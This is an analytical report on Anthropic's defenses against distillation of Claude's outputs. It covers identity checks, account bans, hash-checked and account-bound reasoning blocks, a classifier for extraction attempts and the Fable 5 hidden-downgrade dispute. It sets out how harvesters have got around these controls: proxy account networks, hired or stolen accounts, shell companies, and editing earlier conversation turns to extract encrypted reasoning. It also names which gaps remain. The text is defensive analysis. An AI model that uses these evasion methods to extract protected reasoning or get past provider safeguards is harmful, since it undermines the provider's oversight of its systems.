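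Anthropic's current help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, requires a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card that has a photo, is in good condition and has not expired. Scans, digital licenses and student cards don't count. The user may also have to take a live selfie with a phone. An earlier version of the page also allowed a webcam, and removing that option probably makes it harder to pass off a fabricated video as a live face. Anyone verifying an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

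Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, collects and stores the document and selfie. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but it can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but the help page doesn't give a period. The State of AI reports that the privacy policy doesn't give one either, whereas Roblox, another Persona customer, says that users' images are deleted immediately after processing.

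Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that the section on identity data, added on 8 July 2026, applies only to Free, Pro and Max accounts. Businesses are still subject to checks, because the commercial terms require them to help Anthropic verify who they are and how they use Claude.

A user who fails the identity check because of a blurry photo can try again, use another document or ask for help. A user whom Anthropic has banned can appeal to its Safeguards team through a form. Anthropic also promises business customers that it will make reasonable efforts to give them written notice of a suspension and to restore access once they have fixed the problem. If the two sides can't settle a dispute within 45 days, either can take it to arbitration in San Francisco or, for European customers, in Dublin.

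Anthropic has often taken a customer's money for a while before it bans them. According to Anthropic's IPO prospectus, as cited in TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude bans, 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that Anthropic later found had broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion. TMTPost thinks Chinese users contributed much of it, but the figure covers every kind of violation. These customers bought that much before Anthropic enforced its rules, and enforcing them means giving up a lot of revenue.

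### Special programs and cloud accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had strengthened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, the routes fraudsters used most often to set up accounts. It didn't explain how. Startup credits would obviously appeal to resellers. A place in a security-research program may appeal to fraudsters because it gives them an excuse for requests that would look suspicious from anyone else.

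These programs are likely to become more important. After reviewing the toxin cases and others like them, Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users. If Anthropic limits more of Claude's capabilities to such programs, a false membership will be worth more to a proxy service. Anthropic would then have to check that applicants really work at the laboratory they name, which a passport can't prove.

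Anthropic's rules also apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic (2024) had already required Google Cloud customers to follow its list of countries and its ban on training competing models. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reported that the ownership rule also covers customers of third-party clouds.

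The cloud company, however, opens the account and collects the payment, so Anthropic may never see that two cloud accounts share a card and has to rely partly on the cloud company to notice. Anthropic's systems automatically treat accounts in the same Amazon or Google Cloud organization as linked. This helps with an honest company that has dozens of accounts, but much less with a proxy service, which has good reason to register its accounts separately.

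### Invented people, hired people and stolen keys

The accounts in a proxy network can use invented identities, belong to real people who were paid to register, or belong to genuine customers whose keys someone has stolen. A control that works well against one type of account can have no effect on another.

| Control | Invented identity | Hired real person | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and location checks at sign-up | Stop careless attempts | Rarely help | No use, because the owner signed up honestly |
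| Document and live selfie | Stop it, unless the forgery is good | No use | No use, because the real owner passes |
| Company registration number | Stops a made-up company | No use against a real shell company | No use |
| Links to other suspicious accounts | Often work | Often work | Work only if the thief leaves the same traces |
| Owner checks the bill | No use | No use | Often works |

The selfie check is most useful against invented people. Resellers can buy forgeries, but not as cheaply as a disposable email address.

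When a hired person verifies an account, the document is genuine and the face matches it. Persona can't tell that the person will then hand the account to a broker. Anthropic could refuse to let the same face verify a second account, so that a network of 20,000 verified accounts would need 20,000 people. It hasn't said whether it does this.

Shell companies cause a similar problem. A registration number shows that a company exists, but not who owns it, and the help page doesn't list ownership records as a requirement. The shell company that Anthropic says MiniMax set up could presumably have supplied a name, an address and a registration number. Anthropic can ask a business customer for more, but only once it has a reason to suspect the company. The 50 percent rule therefore depends largely on customers being honest or on Anthropic investigating them.

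An identity check can confirm who owns an account but not who is sending its requests, so a stolen key can get past it. Suppose a programmer at a small software firm in Leeds leaves the firm's API key inside a mobile app, and a thief finds it and sells it to a transfer station. Anthropic notices odd traffic and asks the firm to verify its identity. A director passes the check with a real passport and selfie, and the station carries on using the key.

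Anthropic described a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys. The criminal's loose group also stole AI keys from business software vendors, and one member used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Although the group was hacking, not harvesting Claude's outputs, three weeks is far longer than many distillation accounts now last.

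The request for identification might still help the firm in Leeds if it prompted the director to check the bill. Replacing the key would shut out the station immediately, whereas a ban would mostly punish the victim. The firm already has good reason to watch its spending, because Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including the fees.

Anthropic finds the highest concentration of distillation abuse in new accounts, so it makes sense to check those before older ones. But a station that buys the Leeds key also gets the account's two-year record of good behavior.

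### The case against stricter checks

Any system that looks for proxy accounts will also flag some honest ones. Suppose 30,000 out of 10 million accounts belong to proxy networks, and Anthropic flags 90 percent of those and one in a thousand of the others. It would then flag 27,000 proxy accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. If Anthropic banned all of them, more than a quarter of its bans would be mistakes. If it asked for identification first and 95 percent of the honest users passed, only about 500 of them would lose their accounts, but the hired people behind some of the 27,000 proxy accounts would pass too.

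SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the checks affect a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and give those users a chance to appeal. The article quotes no figures. This is a good defense of the checks if honest users pass them, but complaints since October give some reason to doubt that they do.

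Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was living in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used Claude for work. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia, where Claude is also available, reported similar problems. One of them received a letter saying that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" and that staff had confirmed the findings. The letter did not explain what he had done wrong. Another user appealed unsuccessfully.

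A Russian passport shouldn't matter by itself, because Anthropic's policy restricts locations, not nationalities. Anthropic might treat a passport as evidence of where someone lives if it has nothing better. That would fit Meduza's report that the bans affected people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere. However, if the spokesperson's account is right, Anthropic had already flagged these users for something else. People who pass a check are also less likely to post about it.

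The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic bans users for showing a Chinese passport. EconoTimes describes a user whom Anthropic approved on 31 October, checked again on 12 November and then banned. It also describes others who kept their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, which wouldn't happen under a blanket ban. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality caused the bans or answered the specific complaints.

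A recent US order based on nationality may help explain the suspicion. The order, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, applied only to foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* adds that it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off its other customers too because it had no immediate way to verify users' identities, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. With passports on file, it could have blocked only foreign nationals. But Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the verification policy had nothing to do with those models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from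 flagged Claude users*.

Identity checks raise privacy problems even for users who pass them, because a face can't be changed after a leak the way a password can. The Next Web reported that about 2,500 files were found accessible in an earlier security incident involving Persona's data, though it isn't clear how sensitive they were. Illinois treats a map of someone's facial features as biometric data, and companies that collect it without proper consent face penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that some users also dislike that Founders Fund, an investment firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

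Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, never to train models, and that Persona encrypts it. These precautions are sensible, but a clear deadline for deleting the images would do more to limit the damage from a leak.

The hardest cases are people in barred countries who have no connection to any lab. A student in Chengdu who wants help with a program breaks Anthropic's rules just by signing up. Anthropic's 2025 argument about companies that must obey Beijing doesn't really apply to her. But if Anthropic let individuals in China open accounts, a lab could ask its staff to register as individuals. Anthropic would then have to tell them apart from students by their behavior, which is difficult, as relayed and resold traffic shows.

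A ban can be justified even when the reason given for it is wrong. TMTPost describes a user in mainland China who had kept an account for more than a year and at first wrote to Claude only in English to avoid attention. Anthropic closed the account because its system had classified him as under 18. He said he could have accepted losing it for being Chinese. An adult in a supported country could presumably receive the same notice, and would have much more reason to complain.

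By 12 November, Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or account closures, so nobody outside the company knows how many honest users fail. In the example above, if 60 percent of honest users passed instead of 95 percent, about 4,000 would lose their accounts.

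## The October 2026 changes: making a replacement account less useful

An account network survives bans mainly because a new account can do everything the banned one did. Identity checks make new accounts more expensive but don't limit what they can do. Most of the measures Anthropic described on 12 October make a replacement account less useful to a harvester by protecting Claude's reasoning traces, which are worth more than the answers alone.

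Hiding a model's reasoning is an older defense. Google's Gemini models once showed users their reasoning, and according to Interconnects, Google probably stopped this because it feared distillation. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but harvesters found ways around this by altering the earlier part of a conversation, and with thousands of accounts they could keep trying after every ban.

### Preserved thinking in a two-turn conversation

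Suppose a payroll company has built a coding assistant on Claude. An employee asks it why a tax calculation comes out a cent too high. The company's software sends the API the question, a system prompt (standing instructions, such as "write careful Python") and a list of tools Claude may use, such as a program that opens files. The API returns an encrypted block containing Claude's thinking, followed by a plain-text answer that the payroll code rounds the tax rate too early. Anthropic charges for the thinking as output even though the company can't read it.

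The employee then asks Claude to fix the mistake. Claude doesn't remember the first request, so the software sends everything again: the system prompt, the tools, the first question, the thinking block and the answer, with the new request at the end. The API checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before the thinking block haven't changed since Claude produced it. The new request comes after the block, so this check doesn't limit what the employee can ask.

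If everything matches, Claude reads its earlier reasoning and continues. But if the company's software writes the current time into the system prompt, the prompt no longer matches a minute later, and the API returns an error instead of an answer. The company can avoid the error by having the API drop the thinking block. Anthropic says that Claude then answers without seeing the block, and the response lists which blocks the API dropped. Claude can still read the first question and its own answer, but it may have to work through the rounding problem again, and the company pays for the extra tokens.

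A standard way to build such a check is with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. When Claude produces the block, the server computes

h = H(system prompt, tools, earlier messages)

and encrypts h together with the reasoning. When the block comes back, the server computes the hash of whatever now precedes it and compares the two. Changing a single comma gives a different hash, and the customer can't alter the encrypted copy without the key. The server doesn't even have to keep the conversation. Anthropic may do it differently, but any method that makes the same comparison has the same effect.

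The check works the same way on an operator's first account and its thousandth, so opening another account doesn't help. Unlike a ban, it works even if Anthropic hasn't identified the account as a harvester's.

OpenAI now has a similar check. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that follows an edited message. Anthropic's default disrupts honest customers more, because their software stops until someone changes it, but they find out immediately that something is wrong.

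### Which models and accounts the check covers

Anthropic sells Claude in several lines. Fable is the most capable line on general sale, followed by Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which is the one for fast, high-volume work. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic provides it only to organizations it has verified. In December 2026, the protections cover these models:

| Model | Checks the earlier conversation for accounts opened from 31 August 2026 | Checks it for older accounts | Ties reasoning to the account |
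|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

The check also applies to customers who use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Coverage is less certain through independent routing services. OpenRouter, a legitimate one, tells developers that enforcement on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request, and that they shouldn't rely on edits succeeding. People who use Claude's own apps or Claude Code don't need to do anything, because those products handle the blocks themselves.

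Anthropic began with new accounts, where distillation abuse is most concentrated. Replacement accounts are also usually new. If Anthropic bans 500 exempt accounts that a network opened in June, the operator can open 500 more, but all of them will be subject to the check. Each ban therefore shrinks the network's supply of exempt accounts, unless the operator buys or steals older ones. Starting with new accounts also gave established customers, who have more existing software to update, some time to prepare.

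The exemption also covered keys stolen from older accounts. Anthropic closed this gap on its newest models when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, both models run the check for every account, whatever its age.

### Reasoning that stays with its account

Preserved thinking by itself doesn't stop an operator from moving an unchanged conversation to another account. Some labs save sessions first and try to recover the reasoning later, so if Anthropic bans the account in the meantime, the operator would want to continue from a new one.

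On the four models in the first two rows of the table, a thinking block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it without an error and Claude answers as if it weren't there. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also protects honest customers, because someone who finds a leaked transcript can't use another account to get at private information in its thinking blocks.

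Accounts in the same organization count as linked, so a company keeps Claude's reasoning when it moves between its own accounts. A proxy service that registers its accounts separately to hide their connection loses that reasoning when it switches accounts.

Anthropic says the API can also leave out a thinking block that came from another account if that account is "no longer in good standing". This rule covers the Fable and Mythos models, Opus 5, and all three 5.5 models. On Opus 5.5, for instance, a saved block can move to another account at first, but it may stop working once Anthropic bans the account that produced it. A ban can therefore make thinking blocks the harvester has already saved less useful, which earlier bans could not do. It does not affect the readable parts of the transcript.

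Anthropic also limits which models can read each other's reasoning. Its less capable models have weaker safeguards, so a more capable model's reasoning would be easier to extract if they could read it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's reasoning, but no other model can read theirs. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning, and Opus 4.8 and earlier Opus models can't read Opus 5's. The API drops reasoning blocks that a model isn't allowed to read without returning an error, as it does with blocks used with the wrong account.

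The restriction works in one direction. Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so a customer who moves up to the stronger model keeps the earlier reasoning. If the software has kept the reasoning blocks, a customer who switches from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 and back loses the Fable reasoning only while using Opus.

### Blocking attempts and charging for them

These limits don't stop someone from finding a new way to ask Claude to reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier. In a typical two-stage design, a small, fast model checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate model. If the first model passes on 2 percent of a million requests, the second has to check only 20,000, which makes careful checking practical.

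In October, 许 listed the classifier as running on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model with anti-distillation safeguards. 杨 reports that Anthropic describes the system as about as robust as the one that keeps Claude from helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic also says the system wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand requests.

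Customers can still ask for an explanation. Anthropic suggests that developers ask Claude for a short one, the evidence behind a result, or a summary of what it did. If the classifier blocks a request, they should reword it instead of resending it.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that it blocks as attempts to extract reasoning, even if it blocks them before Claude writes anything, so sending a blocked request again now costs money. Anthropic already charged when it stopped Claude partway through an answer. The customer pays the model's normal rate, so a request with no output costs only the price of its input. For a 10,000-token request to Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens, that is 10 cents.

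That isn't much for one attempt, but it adds up if most attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a blocked attempt costs c, then the average amount wasted on blocked attempts for every success is

c × (1 − p) ÷ p.

OpenAI has published figures for p on its own models. In an internal test, the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54 percent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei. If a harvester had those success rates and paid 10 cents per attempt, blocked requests would add about 9 cents to the cost of each success at 54 percent and $49.90 at 0.2 percent. The charge therefore matters only if the classifier is good.

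The $5 credit that Anthropic gives a new API account covers 50 blocked attempts at 10 cents each. At the lower success rate, those attempts have only about a one in ten chance of yielding a single trace. But a harvester using a stolen key pays nothing, because the charges go to the key's owner, who may notice them.

Accounts that keep trying also face tighter usage limits. If Anthropic cut such an account to 20 requests a day and one attempt in 500 succeeded, the account would produce one trace every 25 days on average. A thousand such accounts would produce 40 a day, which is of little use to a lab that wants millions. An operator can avoid the limit for a while by making only a few attempts from each account, but then needs more accounts to make the same number of attempts.

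Blocked requests probably also help Anthropic identify a few suspicious accounts, which it can use to find the rest. This may help explain how it often bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins, a speed that Radar Digital and 许 both report.

### What a ban costs a network of 1,000 accounts

A hypothetical example shows how these measures work together. A network operator has 1,000 accounts, which cost $30 each. Each account sends 10 requests an hour, day and night, so the network collects 240,000 exchanges a day. Claude writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each one. The operator saves the sessions and can still recover the reasoning from them, but recovery runs two days behind collection.

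Under the old arrangement, Anthropic finds and bans all 1,000 accounts after ten days. By then the operator has 2.4 million exchanges and has recovered the reasoning from all but the 480,000 collected in the last two days. Because of the ban, it spends $30,000 on new accounts and loses the time it takes to set them up, then uses them to finish the job.

With account binding and everything else the same, the new accounts can't use the 480,000 remaining thinking blocks. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the reasoning in each block cost 20 cents to produce, so the operator loses another $96,000 and the ban costs $126,000 in total. The extra loss is only $9,600 if the operator bought its tokens at a tenth of the official price, as customers of transfer stations often do, and if it used stolen keys, somebody else paid for the lost reasoning.

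Faster bans make a bigger difference. If Anthropic closes the accounts after two hours, each has sent only 20 requests:

| | Ban after ten days | Ban after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges collected | 2.4 million | 20,000 |
| Cost of accounts per exchange | 1.25 cents | $1.50 |
| Exchanges with recovered reasoning, if it stays with the account | 1.92 million | None |

In the second case, the operator gets no reasoning because it loses its accounts long before it starts on the saved sessions. It would need 120,000 accounts, costing $3.6 million, to collect as many ordinary exchanges as before.

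An operator would adapt, most simply by recovering the reasoning sooner. But then the accounts would send the suspicious requests while still collecting data, and those requests could expose them.

The two-hour figure also applies only to campaigns that Anthropic detects quickly. An account that relays five or six ordinary questions a day, as Moonshot's accounts did on average, may not send any in its first two hours. Anthropic would have nothing to detect by then, and the account might last for weeks.

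### Accounts with honest owners

Two changes after the October announcement deal with harvesters who hide behind legitimate customers. Since 20 October, a company that offers Claude to its own users or resells access has been able to tell Anthropic which user each request comes from. Anthropic can then ban that user instead of the whole company. This should make it easier to act quickly against a harvester inside a popular app, because a mistaken ban would no longer cut off the app's other users. The system depends on the company reporting its users honestly, so it does nothing to stop a transfer station.

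The other change makes a stolen key less useful. On 5 November, Anthropic introduced a beta feature that lets an organization list the network addresses from which it uses Claude. The API refuses covered requests from any other address, so a transfer station that buys the key can't use it from its own server. The feature suits a firm whose requests all come from its own servers, but it wouldn't help one that has put its key inside a mobile app, because customers' phones connect from many different addresses. That firm would first have to send the app's requests through its own server, which it should do anyway.

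### What harvesters can still collect

The measures that protect reasoning do not stop a harvester from saving ordinary answers and code. Those were most of what the labs wanted in the February cases, since MiniMax's campaign, by far the largest, mainly collected code and tool use.

Tool use is especially hard to protect because Anthropic can't encrypt steps that the customer's software has to carry out. In programming, those steps reveal a good part of Claude's reasoning. For example, Claude might open a file, change the wrong function, run the tests, and then, when they fail, reverse the change and try another. The session doesn't show why Claude suspected the first function, but a student model can still be trained on the mistake, the evidence and the correction.

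Harvesters can also save the summaries and short explanations that Anthropic offers to all its customers. When a lab asks Claude to grade the work of the lab's own model, as DeepSeek did, the grade appears in Claude's ordinary answer.

Relays and transcript sales can also continue, because neither depends on the hidden reasoning. The classifier is unlikely to stop an ordinary question that a lab passes on for a customer.

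Older models also remain less protected. Alibaba's campaign targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and neither preserved thinking nor account binding covers those models.

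## How much the changes achieved and what they cost ordinary users

Anthropic's claim that it cut harvesting by 90 to 99 percent covers only Claude's reasoning. According to Radar Digital, the company calculated the figure from its own estimates of how many reasoning tokens distillers extracted on its platform. A lab that stopped extracting reasoning and collected twice as many finished answers instead would still count towards the reduction.

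### What the 90 to 99 percent figure measures

The size of a cut depends on the starting point. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day from May to July but reached nearly 3 million on its busiest day. A fall to 160,000 a day would be a 90 percent cut from the average and a 95 percent cut from the peak. Anthropic, as quoted by Reuters, compares the present level with the level "before", and a comparison with the summer peak would make the new measures look more effective than a comparison with the average.

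The measures were also very new. The limit on editing conversations began six weeks before the October post, and the charge for blocked requests less than three weeks before it. Anthropic calls the evidence early. According to Radar Digital, it also admits that no highly skilled and determined attacker has yet taken on all the protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. Operators had time in six weeks to notice that a method had stopped working, but they may not have had time to develop another.

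However, the estimate came before Fable 5.2, the first generally available model to apply the editing limit to every account. Protection on the newest models may therefore be better now than in October.

### Less harvesting, better hiding or a move elsewhere

Anthropic can count only the extraction that it detects or can infer. If s is the share of all extraction that its estimate captures, then

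true remainder = reported remainder × (s before ÷ s after).

Suppose Anthropic reports that extraction has fallen to 10 percent of its earlier level. If it detected 80 percent of extraction both before and after the changes, the report is right. If harvesters have become better at hiding and Anthropic now detects only 40 percent, the true level is 20 percent. If it now detects only 8 percent, extraction hasn't fallen at all.

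That last case is unlikely, because the limit on editing works even on accounts that Anthropic hasn't identified. In October, harvesters could no longer use edited conversations on the covered models with any account opened since 31 August. They could still do so with older accounts, at least until Anthropic banned them. The formula matters more for methods that Anthropic hasn't discovered, which its safeguards may not block and its estimate may not count.

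Anthropic could measure s by having one team make 100,000 extraction attempts from accounts that the detection team didn't know about. If the detection team found 60,000 of those attempts, s would be about 60 percent for that kind of campaign.

OpenAI's figures, which show the success rate of extraction attempts falling from 54 to 0.2 percent, come from a different kind of measurement, an internal test. Such a test can use the same attacks on an old model and a new one, so the result doesn't depend on whether real attackers have hidden or left. But it can include only attacks the testers know about. OpenAI treats resisting extraction and detecting campaigns as separate parts of measuring progress, which seems sensible because a provider can improve at one without improving at the other.

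Harvesters may also have moved elsewhere. A lab that buys saved conversations from a vendor doesn't need to send Claude anything. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop but that such purchases remain hard to catch. A lab can also harvest another company's model. In both cases, Anthropic would correctly record less extraction on its own platform even though the lab was still training on American models' outputs.

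### How much could be left

If the reduction applied to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, a 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 million and a 90 percent cut would leave 15 million. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February, which it called "industrial-scale", totaled just over 16 million. The calculation is only an illustration, because Anthropic's estimate counts reasoning tokens, and one exchange can contain far more of them than another.

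The remaining 1.5 million exchanges could still be useful to a lab. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the range Nathan Lambert assumed in February, they would total 15 to 38 billion tokens. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for one stage of training Olmo 3. A lab that collects 151 million exchanges may also discard most of them, and the first million good examples of a skill probably teach a model more than the tenth million. Cutting the data by 99 percent could therefore reduce the benefit to the lab by much less than 99 percent.

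However, Lambert's range covers whole exchanges, including the question and the answer. If the new measures work, harvesters will find it hardest to collect the reasoning, which is the part they value most.

### Why the result depends on the attacker

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that nobody can say whether a defense works without first describing the attacker. They describe an attacker by how many requests it can send, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it control and see.

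The researchers tested antidistillation sampling, a defense that slightly changes the teacher model's choice of words. The change is meant to make its answers worse as training data without making them much less useful to ordinary readers. The test used 5,231 school maths problems, a teacher with about 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a student model with about 3 billion. At the settings they studied, the defense had appeared to cut the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent.

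That advantage shrank when the attacker cleaned the text in simple ways before training. When the researchers then let the attacker send at least twice as many requests for the same set of questions, the student did almost as well at the three weakest of the five settings as one trained on undefended answers. When the API also gave the attacker a little more control over the answers, enough requests nearly cancelled the defense at all five settings.

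Libon and colleagues did not test Anthropic's safeguards, most of which work differently from what they tested, so these percentages don't apply to them. But their description of an attacker fits account networks well. They point out that an attacker can send more requests by spreading them across several accounts. Anthropic's fast bans limit how many requests an attacker can send, and preserved thinking limits what the attacker can control.

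Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99 percent therefore measures how well the safeguards worked against the harvesters Anthropic faced in early autumn 2026, with the accounts and methods they had then. A lab with ten times as many accounts, or a better method, might do much better.

### How much distillation helps Chinese labs

The value of these defenses also depends on how much Chinese labs gain from Claude's outputs. In the February response on Interconnects, Lambert agreed that the harvested data could meaningfully improve a model but doubted that distillation was crucial to the labs' capabilities. He thought the benefit was uneven. A lab with no good way to train a particular skill can improve quickly by copying it from Claude. But researchers have often found that a stronger model's outputs unexpectedly make the model trained on them worse, so choosing which outputs to use is itself a research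 problem.

Lambert's main argument was that in reinforcement learning, the model being trained has to produce its own attempts at each task, which takes most of the computing power. Claude's attempts can't replace them, so a lab still needs many chips. He accepted that distillation saves computing power elsewhere, because Anthropic's servers generate the examples, and he considered distillation a natural choice for labs that have money but can't buy enough chips. Even so, he expected limits on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation.

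Some of this now looks dated. Lambert was responding to 16 million exchanges, and Alibaba's campaign alone was more than nine times as large. If its exchanges were as long as he assumed, they totaled 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Harvesters have also used Claude for more than generating examples to copy. It graded answers for DeepSeek, helped Alibaba build practice tasks, and reconstructed programming environments for Xiaomi. The labs can use all of this directly in reinforcement learning, although they still need their own chips to run it.

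*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that small models generally did best with distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and that some defenses that seemed effective after distillation stopped working after reinforcement learning. If large models behave the same way, Lambert is right that a lab can't build a leading model through distillation alone, but harvested data may still give its reinforcement learning a better start.

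Wildeford is more worried in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. He argues that AI systems are becoming central to AI research, so distillation can also improve a rival's starting position for developing later capabilities. This is plausible, especially since Alibaba used Claude as a research assistant, but the argument doesn't show how large the effect is. The best test would compare two versions of one lab's model, one trained with Claude's outputs and one without, and only the labs can run it. For now, Toner's view that distillation is one factor among others fits the evidence better than the claim that Chinese progress mainly depends on it.

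### When half the blocks are mistakes

Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. If harvesting attempts are also rare, honest customers can still account for a large share of the blocks.

Take 10 million requests, a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1 percent, and a classifier that catches 95 percent of harvesting attempts. (Anthropic's false-positive rate is lower than this, and the 95 percent is an assumption.)

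| Share of requests that are harvesting | Harvesting requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 51% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 9,999 | 91% |

In general, if h is the share of requests that are harvesting, d is the share of those that the classifier catches and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are mistakes = f(1 − h) ÷ [f(1 − h) + dh].

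From each row to the next, Anthropic blocks almost the same number of honest customers' requests but 90 percent fewer harvesters' requests. If the safeguards deter enough harvesters to cut their share of requests from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, about half of the remaining blocks will be mistakes, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

Anthropic therefore shouldn't treat a single block as proof of harvesting. For identifying repeat offenders, the share of an account's requests that the classifier blocks is a better guide than the number. An honest business that sends 100,000 requests a month could have 100 of them blocked, while a harvester's new account might have only ten blocked before Anthropic closes it.

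Even that share can mislead, because false positives probably aren't spread evenly. A tutoring app that asks Claude to explain every step of a calculation looks more like a harvester than a menu-translation app does. Its false-positive rate could be several times the average without raising the overall figure much.

Errors also add up over long tasks. A coding agent may send 200 requests while it repairs one program. If each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of a wrongful block, the chance that at least one fails is

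1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

The developer's software then has to reword the request and try again, or a person has to step in.

### What developers pay

Honest customers pay for some of these mistakes. Anthropic charges for blocked requests only in categories where it measures a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If the classifier is equally likely to flag long and short requests, these charges come to less than a thousandth of what honest customers spend on input. Individual charges can be more annoying, because each request resends the whole conversation. A mistaken block late in a session of 200,000 tokens would cost $2 at Fable 5.1's standard input price.

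Rewriting software is probably a bigger burden on developers than the charges. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many programs replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. If a program summarizes the first 80 messages and keeps the last 20, the text before any thinking blocks in those 20 has changed, so the API returns an error. Anthropic thinks this is the most common reason developers have to change their programs. Programs that insert reminders into earlier messages, or change Claude's tools during a session, can fail in the same way.

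Anthropic offers replacements for some of these methods. One beta feature summarizes older messages on Anthropic's side and keeps recent ones word for word. Another lets a program add or remove tools without changing the earlier part of the conversation. A developer who uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft has to check whether that company offers these features yet.

Until then, a developer can have the API drop the affected thinking blocks, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because it can significantly increase output token use. For example, if Claude had to redo 3,000 tokens of reasoning on each of 40 turns, the session would use another 120,000 output tokens, costing $4.80 on Fable 5.2.

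Developers who make the changes may later save some money and get faster responses, because the API can more often reuse its processing of the earlier part of a conversation when that part stays the same. But they had to make the changes because other people were harvesting Claude's outputs. Developers with older accounts had to make them when they moved to Fable 5.2, even if Anthropic had never suspected them of anything.

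### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden downgrades

In June 2026, Anthropic faced a backlash over a safeguard that, unlike the error messages developers see, was invisible to users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that researchers found it in the 319-page safety document for Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. When someone used the model for certain work on advanced AI development, Anthropic silently passed the request to a less capable model.

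This safeguard targeted people using Claude to build AI systems, not distillation as such, but it raises the same question of whether Anthropic should tell users when it has restricted them. Because a hidden downgrade still returns an answer, a harvester may not realize that Anthropic has flagged the request. But an honest researcher comparing Fable 5 with other models could also have missed the downgrade and recorded a weaker model's answer as Fable 5's. Customers of dishonest resellers face the same problem.

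Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, wrote that if the aim was to slow AI development, the company with the best model should stop using it for that work and let everyone else have access.

The day after the release, Anthropic said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologized, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic kept the restriction, though, saying that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude and that it didn't want to help foreign adversaries, for instance by improving their chips. It also said that the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work would be unaffected.

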